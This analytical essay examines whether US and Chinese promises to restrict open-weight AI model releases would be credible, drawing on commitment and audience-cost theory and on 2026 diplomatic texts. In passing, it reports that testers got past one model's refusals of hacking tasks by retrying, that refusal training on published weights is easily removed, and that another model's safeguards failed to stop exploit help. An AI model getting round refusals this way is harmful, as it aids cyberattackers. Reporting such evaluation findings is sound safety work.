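# Credible commitment and regime type in US and Chinese promises to restrain AI weight releases

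## Open-weight releases and what Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and alter the model. The United States and China have not promised each other to stop their developers from publishing the weights of models above an agreed level of danger. If they tried to make such a promise, each would have to judge whether the other's commitment was credible. In international relations theory, a credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because keeping it will still be possible and worthwhile when the time comes. The two governments work so differently that one's promise could be credible even if the other's was not.

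### What publication allows, and why nobody can undo it

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only through an interface it controls, so it can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a developer permanently gives up these options when it publishes the weights. Published weights retain some protection, mainly from training the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often reverse that training easily. Even without reversing it, AISI's testers got past the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals of some hacking tasks by trying again a few times.

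Publishing weights also has benefits, some of which would be lost under a promise of restraint. A hospital or a ministry can run an open model on its own machines without sending data elsewhere. Users can adapt the model to a particular job, they pay only for computing, and no supplier can change or discontinue the version they depend on. Some safety research also needs access to weights, including part of AISI's own.

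Once other people have copied a model's weights, neither the developer nor its government can recall every copy. This makes a promise to restrain releases different from most promises between governments. If a state breaks a tariff agreement, the injured side can retaliate and the offender can lower the tariff again, but retaliation cannot undo even one forbidden release of a dangerous model. A promise to restrain releases therefore has to hold every time, even when breaking it is most tempting.

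### What a release threshold could measure

A release threshold is an agreed level of capability or risk above which a developer may not publish a model's weights. Negotiators could tie it to what a model does in tests. Such tests already exist for cyberattacks. One is AISI's "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. For biology, testers might check whether the model gives a non-specialist real practical help in producing a pathogen.

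The other obvious measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A developer knows this figure before it has anything to publish, and two governments would have less room to dispute it than the design of a test. But compute is only a proxy for danger. Developers keep learning to get more out of the same number of operations, so a fixed limit would let more capable models through each year. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues for evaluating and controlling specific high-risk capabilities instead of whole models. That fits a tested threshold better than a compute limit, although a developer would have to remove the dangerous capability before release, because publishing the weights publishes everything in them.

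For illustration, a promise (which neither government has proposed) might read as follows:

> Each party shall prohibit developers in its jurisdiction from publishing the weights of any model that, with its safeguards removed, completes the agreed 32-step network attack without human help.

Even a sentence this short leaves much to settle. It mentions safeguards because users can remove them. To define "completes", the parties would have to fix the number of attempts and the computing budget. AISI allowed each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. A test before release would have to allow for what determined users might achieve with months of work on the weights. The simulated networks have no active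 defenders, so completing one does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

The hardest part of the commitment to carry out may be the promise to "prohibit" releases. A government that signs a missile treaty limits weapons it owns, but here it would be promising on behalf of private developers, such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, or any American firm that chose to publish. To keep the promise, the government must want to stop a release, learn of the plan in time, and be able to make the firm obey before the upload, and signing an agreement doesn't guarantee any of these. A later order would be useless because, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out, no lab can enforce a guardrail on weights that are already public.

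### Who would give up more

A promise to restrain weight releases would restrict China more than the United States, at least at first, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the leading American models are closed. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, though it remained well behind the strongest closed American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks in a joint British and American evaluation, The Decoder reports, but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

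In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models from February. The seven-month estimate comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. The gap had narrowed from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It might widen again, because two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

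A newer estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber capability. Barry used a different index, from the research group Epoch AI, so the larger number is poor evidence that the gap has widened again. The gap looks smaller on general capability, where Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026.

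If the two governments set the threshold at the level of today's best closed models, by these estimates it would bind nobody for perhaps half a year, and then Chinese developers first. The leading American firms would be promising to do what they already do. Washington would also gain more than Beijing from the other side's restraint. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has complained that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used for cyberattacks.

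The American promise is not necessarily the safer one. A promise is easy to believe while its maker gives up nothing by keeping it, but it is a poor guide to what the maker will do if that changes. An American developer might decide next year that publishing its weights is the best way to win back customers from Chinese rivals.

### Chengdu, July 2026: support for open source

Two joint texts deal with open models, and both lean towards more publication. On 23 July 2026, digital ministers of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 member economies include the United States and China, issued a statement in Chengdu under a Chinese chairman. APEC (2026) noted the important role of "trusted open-source approaches" and encouraged members to support "open-source models and projects that employ strong security assurance". APEC (2026) repeated the passage on security assurance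 the next day, in the statement of a separate forum on AI. Open source is a looser and often broader term than open weight, since it can also cover a model's code and training data.

The APEC ministers offer encouragement in their statement but commit to nothing. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) makes the statement sound firmer by reporting that the 21 economies had "signed" it. The ministers do not define strong security assurance or say who would check for it, and a developer that published weights without any would breach no commitment. However, they attached a condition to their support, which a negotiator could use as a starting point for a release threshold.

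### Washington, September 2026: a dialogue and an incident channel

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had just held their first dialogue on AI, within their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington then gave the dialogue formal standing. The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese text comes from the State Council, China's cabinet. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both.

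| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

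The passages match in substance but differ in vocabulary. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use it, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The term appears neither in the Chinese text nor in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a bulletin published the same day by the state news agency Xinhua. The name itself matters little, but a similar disagreement between the two accounts over the definition of a dangerous model would matter a great deal.

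Both governments promised to hold talks and to warn each other of incidents through a dedicated channel. Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reported that nearly two months later, it still had not been made public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. An alert threshold determines what a government must report after something has gone wrong, while a release threshold would have to apply before then.

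The two governments also seem to want different things from the dialogue. When a reporter asked whether it would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel, while welcoming exchanges with Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, offered a more hopeful view, interpreting the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

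### Shenzhen, November 2026: spoken understandings

Before the leaders met again, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Bessent described what Washington expected. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans to share testing methods. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) gives a fuller wording, in which Bessent expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the closest the record of the dialogue comes to the subject of weights, since a release threshold would require testing models before publication. But governments can compare testing methods without agreeing that any result should stop a release.

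Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum. The quotations come from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's account and not the strongest source. It quotes Xi on the general state of relations but not on guardrails. On the same day, Trump said that he opposed strong regulation to control the technology and would not allow it.

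The understanding on military AI is a little more definite. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He first described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". These are very different promises. An agreed text would show which one the leaders made, but the report gives only Bessent's account. Both versions concern how armed forces use AI, and neither would stop a developer from releasing model weights.

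It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. EconoTimes still described the talks as due on 17 November, and in AsiaOne's report Bessent mentions the leaders' meeting but no separate session. The leaders' conversation may have served as the promised exchange, officials may have met without publicity, or the round may have been delayed.

None of these agreements sets a threshold for releasing model weights. The Chengdu ministers encouraged open models with good security, the September texts provide for talks and warnings, and the Shenzhen understandings cover undefined guardrails and the use of force.

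### Two claims about what would make a promise believable

If the two governments did write down a threshold, an outsider could judge their promises in two ways, with opposite results. The first is by how fast each government can act. Nobody can recall published weights, so if a developer is a day away from uploading a dangerous model, its government must be able to stop it that day. A government that can simply give the order can keep its promise, while one that must first find a legal power and then defend it in court may fail even if it is sincere. By this reasoning, Beijing's promise is more believable because Beijing can act faster.

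The rival claim concerns what happens after the promise, once keeping it becomes difficult. A government that can order its firms to withhold weights can just as quickly let them publish, with few domestic constraints to stop it. If a law binds both the government and the firms, the government must change or defy that law to drop the promise, and foreigners can usually see it do so. On this view, limits on a government's power make its promises believable, so Washington's promise is more credible than Beijing's if a law backs it.

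## What makes a promise between governments believable

When two governments sign an agreement about weight releases, both may sincerely want it to hold. But each has to guess whether the other will still want that, and be able to act on it, when a developer has a dangerous model ready to upload. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. They developed the theory by studying ransoms, flood defences and wars, and most of it also applies to model weights. The main exception is retaliation, which works badly against a release that nobody can undo.

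### The commitment problem

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) points out that a corporation's legal privileges include the right to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because its partners would have no protection if it broke its word. Exposure to lawsuits lets a company make promises that others can rely on. A harder case is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly swear not to, but the bargain may still fail because nothing holds him to it once he is free. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to give the kidnapper material for blackmail, so that the kidnapper could punish him for talking. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled realizing in graduate school that "the power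 to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

In Schelling's account, an agreement needs a promise whenever it leaves a party any incentive to cheat. An agreement on weight releases would leave plenty of incentive, because a government whose developers published weights while the other side's held back could gain users and influence abroad. No court could enforce the agreement against that government.

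Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found that even a well-meaning government faces this difficulty in its ordinary policies. Suppose the government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will never put up levees there. If people believed this, they would stay away. But they know that once houses are standing, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. So they build, and the government puts up the levees. Patents raise the same problem. The government does well to promise an inventor a monopoly before the invention exists, but afterwards the public would be better off if everyone could use it freely.

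With two periods the argument takes only a few lines. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in the first and second period, x₁ and x₂ what citizens do in each, and S a measure of how well society does. Citizens look ahead, so x₁ depends on the π₂ they expect. A government that could fix both policies at the start would take this into account when choosing π₂. A government that waits until the second period can no longer change x₁, so it leaves out the term

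(∂x₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The first factor is the effect of expected policy on early behaviour, and the term in brackets is the effect of that behaviour on society. Unless one of them is zero, the best plan is no longer best once the first period is over. A government that waits to decide has no way to make its successors care about expectations that have already affected behaviour. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem is not shortsightedness, since this government considers the whole future.

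In the case of weight releases, the rival government takes the citizens' place. x₁ is its decision to hold its own developers back this year, and π₂ is the first government's decision about publication next year. Announcing restraint is useful because it encourages the rival to hold back. Once the rival has done so for a year, the first government only has to consider what it would gain or lose from a release now. Developers at home resemble the people on the flood plain even more closely. A firm that expects its government to give way may spend heavily on training an open model above the threshold. The finished model, with its investors and waiting users, then gives the government a reason to allow the release.

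*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses the same idea to explain why states fight. War is costly, so before any war there should be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may still fail to reach it if one of them would later have an incentive to break the terms and no higher authority can enforce them. In this part of Fearon's argument, each side understands the other's motives perfectly and distrusts the bargain for that reason. The US-China dialogue can clear up misunderstandings, but it does not remove an incentive to cheat.

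Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worried that "commitment problem" could become a catch-all label, and looked for the conditions under which bargains fail. They fail, Powell argues, when power shifts rapidly and by a large amount. A state that is weak now but will soon be strong has to buy off its rival by promising it a share of future gains. Once strong, it will want that share back. The rival foresees this and acts while it still has the advantage. In one simple case, war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to jump by Δ. States that care enough about the future then fight if Δ(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a tenth of the value, a jump of just over 11 percentage points is enough to cause war.

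The same mechanism applies to a dispute over model releases, although these numbers have no direct counterpart there. A threshold that barely constrains Chinese developers when Beijing agrees to it might soon cause them to lose their lead among open models. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. In the case of weights, mistrust is more likely to lead each government to let its developers publish before the other side's do.

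Powell also gives several reasons why a party may be unable to bind its future self, including anarchy between states, the absence of the rule of law, and the inability of one Congress to bind another. Critics of Beijing's promises usually cite the absence of the rule of law, and critics of Washington's can argue that the next Congress would not be bound, so the theory does not favour either government in advance.

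### Tying hands and sinking costs

A government can make its promise more believable by accepting a loss up front or by ensuring that it will suffer one later if it backs out. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, calls the first sinking costs and the second tying hands. Mobilising troops is an example of sinking costs. Leaders can tie their hands through audience costs, the political damage they suffer at home if they abandon a public commitment. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

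Suppose a government spends a billion dollars on a national centre for testing AI models. The spending suggests that the people in office take the danger seriously. But it is a sunk cost, gone whether or not they later allow a release, so it doesn't make a release less attractive, and it is poor evidence of what their successors will do. A law that lets a court stop the upload ties the government's hands. It places little burden on a government that keeps its word, but makes the promise harder to break. With weight releases, the main worry is a change of mind, or of government, some years later, so tied hands should count for more than sunk costs.

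A government that binds itself tightly also takes a risk, because it will find it harder to respond if the two sides have set the threshold badly or the other side cheats.

International institutions can create commitments or serve as costly signals, according to Martin's *International Institutions* (2010). A joint testing body for AI models might do some of both. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two mechanisms to Fearon's two and found in experiments that each of the four can improve credibility when the costs are high.

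### Governments that will not and governments that cannot

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, describes international negotiation as a game at two tables. Foreign counterparts sit at one, and the legislators, agencies, interest groups and advisers whose support the leader needs at home sit at the other. An agreement can fail because a government chooses to break its promise (voluntary defection) or because a leader who wants to keep the promise cannot win enough support at home (involuntary defection). In one case of involuntary defection, Congress refused to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, although American negotiators had agreed to end it in the Kennedy Round of trade talks.

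Putnam's main case is the 1978 Bonn summit, where President Carter promised to lift controls on oil prices as part of a wider economic bargain. Germany and Japan carried out their parts more than six months before Carter acted. By then he seemed to have an overwhelming temptation to back out, but virtually nobody on either side of the argument within his administration dismissed the pledge as irrelevant. During the negotiations, the other governments had worried much more about whether Carter could deliver than about whether he would cheat. Bonn is weak evidence about rivals, though, because it is a single case and the governments were allies with many other reasons to keep one another's trust.

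Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic process, formal or informal, that is needed to endorse or implement an agreement. The process need not be democratic; in 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. The idea therefore applies to China too, where a ministry, a provincial government or an AI firm might obstruct an order from the central leadership. If an American developer persuades a court to block a ban, or a Chinese developer uploads a model before officials notice, the result is involuntary defection.

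Putnam also observes that tight constraints at home can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that a worse deal would never pass. But the same constraints make involuntary defection more likely. A president who has to satisfy many veto players (people or bodies that can block a change of policy) may therefore win a better agreement on weights and then fail to carry it out. Iida (1996) turned Putnam's metaphor into a formal model in *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* and found that incomplete information about the preferences of domestic actors is crucial to such failures, because negotiators who knew exactly what Congress and the developers would accept would not sign anything else.

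Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a government chose to break its promise or was unable to keep it, and a leader can exploit this by passing off a deliberate breach as an unavoidable one. After a forbidden release, Beijing could blame a disobedient firm and Washington could blame a judge. Mistaking one kind of breach for the other would matter because penalties may discourage deliberate cheating, but they do not give a government the powers it lacks.

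The distinction between voluntary and involuntary defection helps explain the disagreement about regime type. The case for Beijing rests on speed and assumes that the risk of involuntary defection is low. The case for Washington rests on legal limits and assumes that the risk of voluntary defection is low, as did Douglass North and Barry Weingast's explanation of why lenders came to trust the English crown. Both could be right, in which case the comparison depends on how large each risk is.

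### A worked example with invented numbers

Let v be the chance that a government drops the promise in a given year. Let i be the chance that it cannot make its developers comply, in a year when it still wants to. The promise survives the year only if neither happens:

chance of surviving one year = (1 − v)(1 − i).

If both risks stay constant, the chance that the promise survives three years is this number cubed. Nobody has measured v or i for either government, and the values in the table are made up. They assume that Beijing is more likely to change its mind and Washington more likely to lose control of its developers.

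| | v | i | Survives one year | Survives three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Washington | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Washington with a statute | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

Beijing's promise is slightly more likely to hold, although Beijing is 50% more likely to change its mind. A statute giving an American agency clear power to stop an upload might cut Washington's i to 0.04, and any value below about 0.084 would reverse the order. Washington also leads if Beijing's v is 0.17 instead of 0.15. Nobody can estimate such risks to within two percentage points, so the ranking means little. The example is more useful for showing how quickly modest yearly risks accumulate. An agreement needs both promises to hold, and if the two are independent, the chance of that without the statute is about 0.67 over one year and 0.30 over three.

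The size of i depends partly on how many firms could break the promise. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student's prize essay, counts perhaps two dozen organisations at the AI frontier across the two countries, compared with the 50,000 exporters that complicated US controls on Chinese goods in 2019. Having so few firms makes enforcement easier, but small risks still add up. If a dozen American developers each had an independent 1% chance per year of publishing a forbidden model against the government's wishes, i would be about 0.11.

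Multiplying the two terms is exact only because i refers to years in which the government still wants to keep its promise. If i were estimated over all years, multiplying would require the two risks to be independent. They probably are not, since a government that is losing interest in a promise will also police it less. If the invented values of i covered all years, the chance of Washington's promise surviving one year could lie between 0.80, if the two failures never coincide, and 0.90, if they always do. The chance for Beijing's could lie between 0.82 and 0.85, so either promise might be the more likely to survive.

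A statute might also change v along with i. It could make the promise harder to drop, or make it a target for politicians who dislike the law. The risks probably also vary from year to year. They may jump when a new leader takes office, or when a developer finally has a model that seems worth breaking the promise for. The formula also leaves out how much harm a breach does and whether the other side would notice it. And it takes v as given, although a government's willingness to keep a promise depends partly on what it expects the other side to do in return.

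### When restraint enforces itself

Governments often keep promises without a court because they expect to deal with each other again. The standard model of this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each government either holds its developers back or lets them publish. There are four possible payoffs:

- T, the temptation, goes to a government that publishes while the other holds back.
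- R, the reward, goes to each government when both hold back.
- P, the punishment, goes to each when both publish.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a government that holds back alone.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a government gets its best payoff (T) by publishing weights while the other holds back, its second best (R) if both hold back, its third best (P) if both publish, and its worst (S) if it alone holds back. If these payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, each government does better in a single round by publishing, whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore publish and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back.

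Now let the rounds continue indefinitely, and suppose each government holds back as long as the other does but publishes in every round after a breach. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It is low if the government is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Holding back forever is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which equals R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T once and P ever after, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

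δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, so each government must value the next round at least half as much as the present one. A textbook example in *16.6 Supergames*, in which two firms choose between high and low prices, gives the same answer because its payoffs of 25, 15 and 5 are each five times as large, which leaves the ratio the same.

Laboratory evidence supports the condition up to a point. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, players cooperated less as they gained experience, until they rarely cooperated. In their 2016 survey of such experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, they found that cooperation was more likely where it could be an equilibrium, but not guaranteed. Two governments that satisfied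 the condition might therefore still fail to trust each other.

Doubt about whether the agreement will last also lowers δ. Suppose a government values next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's and thinks the agreement has a 0.67 chance of lasting the year, with failures coming from causes outside the game, such as a change of leadership or a court ruling. If both sides publish after a collapse, the government's effective δ is 0.9 × 0.67, or about 0.60, which is still above one half. If the chance of survival fell to 0.55, δ would drop just below one half and the government would do better to cheat first. So an agreement can fail because each side expects it to, even if both would otherwise have kept it.

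### What irrevocable release changes

In this model, each government holds back because the other would respond to a release with its own. Fearon's 1995 article describes a case where such threats fail. Two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Repeated encounters cannot make them cooperate, however long they expect to share the town, because the victim of a betrayal may not live to retaliate. The parallel with AI is only partial, since a state would normally survive its rival's release of a dangerous model and could still respond. But it could not undo the release, and publishing a model of its own would be a poor response.

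If the second model gave attackers abilities that the first one lacked, they could also use them against the retaliating government's own hospitals and companies. If it added little because the first release had already made the capability available to everyone, the cheating government would have little to fear beyond lost customers. Where the added danger is large, S may even be higher than P, because releasing a second dangerous model would be even worse than holding back alone. The game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and the threat to publish in return is no longer believable.

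Cooperation requires more patience when punishment is weaker. If a cheating government expects 2 in each later round instead of 1, δ must be at least 2/3. If it expects 3, the same as under mutual restraint, δ must be 1, and no government is that patient. The condition also omits S, so it does not reflect how badly a breach hurts the side that kept its word. This omission matters most for involuntary defection, because the threat of retaliation cannot deter a breach that the other government was already trying to prevent.

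Each release threshold is therefore close to a game that the two governments play only once. After someone publishes a model that can complete a given network attack, keeping other models with the same ability private achieves much less. Repetition can support the agreement only if it comes from somewhere other than a single threshold.

The governments might agree on a series of thresholds, starting with the attack on an undefended simulated network, then moving to defended networks and later to help with pathogens. A government that cheated early would endanger all the later agreements. Schelling recommends this kind of division. If two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays as well, both may be tempted to cheat, but if they pay in small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment. Schelling also suggests settling minor matters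 first for practice, and Washington and Beijing could practise on the incident channel and the exchange of testing methods. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, discusses strategies of this kind as ways to lengthen "the shadow of the future", the influence of expected dealings on present choices. Shorter rounds also help, because a government that values a benefit a year away at 0.8 of its present worth values one six months away at about 0.89.

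But danger is harder to divide into stages than money, because a developer might pass several thresholds with a single model, and releasing it could do most of the harm that the whole series of agreements was meant to prevent. The series would also be weaker if both governments came to regard some threshold as the last one that mattered. Neither would then have later agreements to lose by breaking the agreement on that threshold, and knowing this would give them less reason to keep the one before it.

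Careful wording can reduce the damage from mistakes. Schelling advises tying a bargain to something both sides can observe, even if it is not what they really care about, and setting fixed limits that leave little to judgement. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer must have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability. It suggests leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards apply when tests show the capability is near. A buffer would also give a slower government time to use its legal powers before weights are published, which would reduce the advantage Beijing gets from speed.

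The two states can also punish a breach through their other dealings. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argue in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* that whether reciprocity works depends partly on linkages among issues. Washington could answer a forbidden Chinese release by tightening controls on chips, and Beijing could answer an American one by restricting exports of rare earth minerals, of which China supplies roughly 70% of the world total, according to China Focus. These penalties put no more weights into circulation, and a government can lift them later. If a cheating government would otherwise get 3 in each later round, penalties that reduced that payoff by 2 would bring the required δ back down to one half.

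Those penalties would have to last, and firms tend to find ways around them. China's share of direct US imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, as China Focus reports, while total US goods imports kept rising because companies moved their sourcing to Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. Linking the issues also means that a quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan could lead either government to abandon its promise on weights, even if no developer had published anything forbidden.

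## Audience costs: who punishes a leader for breaking the promise

Because retaliation works badly against a forbidden release, punishment may have to come from inside the leader's own country. Audience costs, mentioned earlier as a way of tying hands, are the political damage a leader would suffer at home for breaking a promise. The evidence that they give democracies an advantage, as many political scientists have thought, is weaker than it once looked, and nearly all of it concerns threats of war.

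### Fearon's argument

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis as a war of attrition. At each moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation continues. A bluffer would be reluctant to keep escalating and face that growing penalty, so the other side can learn from a leader's escalation whether the leader would really fight.

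For audience costs to make a promise credible, the leader must make the promise in public, and an audience at home must see the leader break it and punish the leader for doing so. The foreign government must also know that the audience would do this, because a penalty it doesn't know about cannot change what it expects.

An audience cost is the penalty for the retreat itself. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) explains that Fearon distinguishes between the loss of whatever is in dispute and the additional penalty for giving it up after publicly refusing to. If Washington let a developer publish a dangerous model and criminals used it to shut down hospitals, voters would be furious, but mostly about the hospitals. They would feel that anger even if the president had never promised anything, so only their extra anger at the broken promise counts as an audience cost.

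Fearon expected democracies to have stronger audiences, since voters can remove a leader at the next election. In his model, the side with the stronger audience is always less likely to back down, and military strength has no direct effect once the crisis has begun. He concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states, although the audiences he had in mind also included rival ministers and politburos.

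Later researchers often overlooked that qualification. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco point out in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* that researchers traditionally used a country's democracy score as a stand-in for its audience costs. A study that does this assumes the link between elections and audience costs instead of testing it.

### What American voters punish

Audience costs are hard to observe because a leader who expects a heavy penalty for bluffing will avoid bluffing. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) avoided this problem with survey experiments. Respondents read about a country that had sent its army into a neighbouring one. In one version the American president stayed out of the conflict, and in another the president threatened to send troops and then did not. The United States took no action in either version, so any difference in approval came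 from the empty threat. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher among those who read about the threat, and most of those who disapproved said they disliked the president saying one thing and doing another.

But some respondents may have disliked the threat itself. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger designed a 2016 experiment to separate this reaction from disapproval of inconsistency. They found that part of the penalty was for threatening force, which they call a belligerence cost, and concluded that experiments like Tomz's may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency. If so, a leader who breaks a promise of restraint should expect a smaller penalty than one who backs down from a threat, because the promise involved no threat of force.

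Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested a similar case in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). They recruited 2,226 Americans online and included a scenario in which a president promises to stay out of a conflict and later joins it. The table shows the share of respondents who approved.

| What the president did in the end | Had said so beforehand | Had said the opposite | Had said the opposite, then cited new information |
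|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed out | 51% | 29% | 65% |
| Used force | 53% | 41% | 51% |

An empty threat lowered the president's approval by 22 points, and a broken promise to stay out lowered it by 12. In the last column, where new information showed that the change of course served American interests and that military experts agreed with it, the drop for the broken promise was only 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

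Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons why respondents were more lenient about the broken promise than the broken threat. Respondents more often assumed, without being told, that the president who broke the promise had learned something new. They may also have understood "will stay out" to mean "will stay out for now", since the promise came with no conditions, whereas the threat specified what would trigger it. Levy and colleagues did not test the second explanation. If it is right, audiences would punish a leader more for breaking a precise release threshold than for breaking a general promise of guardrails.

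### Audiences without elections

An autocrat can also lose office for a foreign policy failure. In 2008 Jessica Weeks argued that autocrats can generate audience costs too, if people inside the regime are able and willing to punish them and foreigners can see this. These insiders struggle to coordinate because each will join a move against the leader only if enough others do, and asking around is dangerous when the leader controls the secret police. The Soviet officials who removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 could organise because he did not control the KGB. They also had little to fear from his fall, since nearly all the top officials kept their posts afterwards.

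Weeks compared how often states responded to military challenges with military action in disputes between 1946 and 1999. A low rate suggests that the targeted states took the challenger seriously. The estimated probability of a military response was about 0.27 when the challenger was a democracy or a single-party regime, and 0.48 when it was a personalist regime, where one person dominates. Democracies had seemed more credible than autocracies because all autocracies were grouped together.

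China was a single-party regime in those years, which might put Beijing's promises level with Washington's, but by Weeks's criteria it has since moved towards the personalist group, for which Weeks's theory predicts low audience costs. Those criteria include whether the leader personally controls the security forces and whether access to high office depends on the leader's favour. China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and in 2022 Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader with allies filling the top committee. China may not be fully personalist, since the party still has its own organisation and rules. But foreigners can't easily tell how much Xi has to fear from his colleagues, and a danger they can't see doesn't make his promises more credible.

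The wider public is another possible audience. Weiss (2013) argues in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that anti-foreign protests let authoritarian leaders show that they are vulnerable at home. Repressing such protests is risky and politically damaging, so foreigners can learn from a government's decision to allow or stifle them. Beijing allowed demonstrations after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and prevented them after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001.

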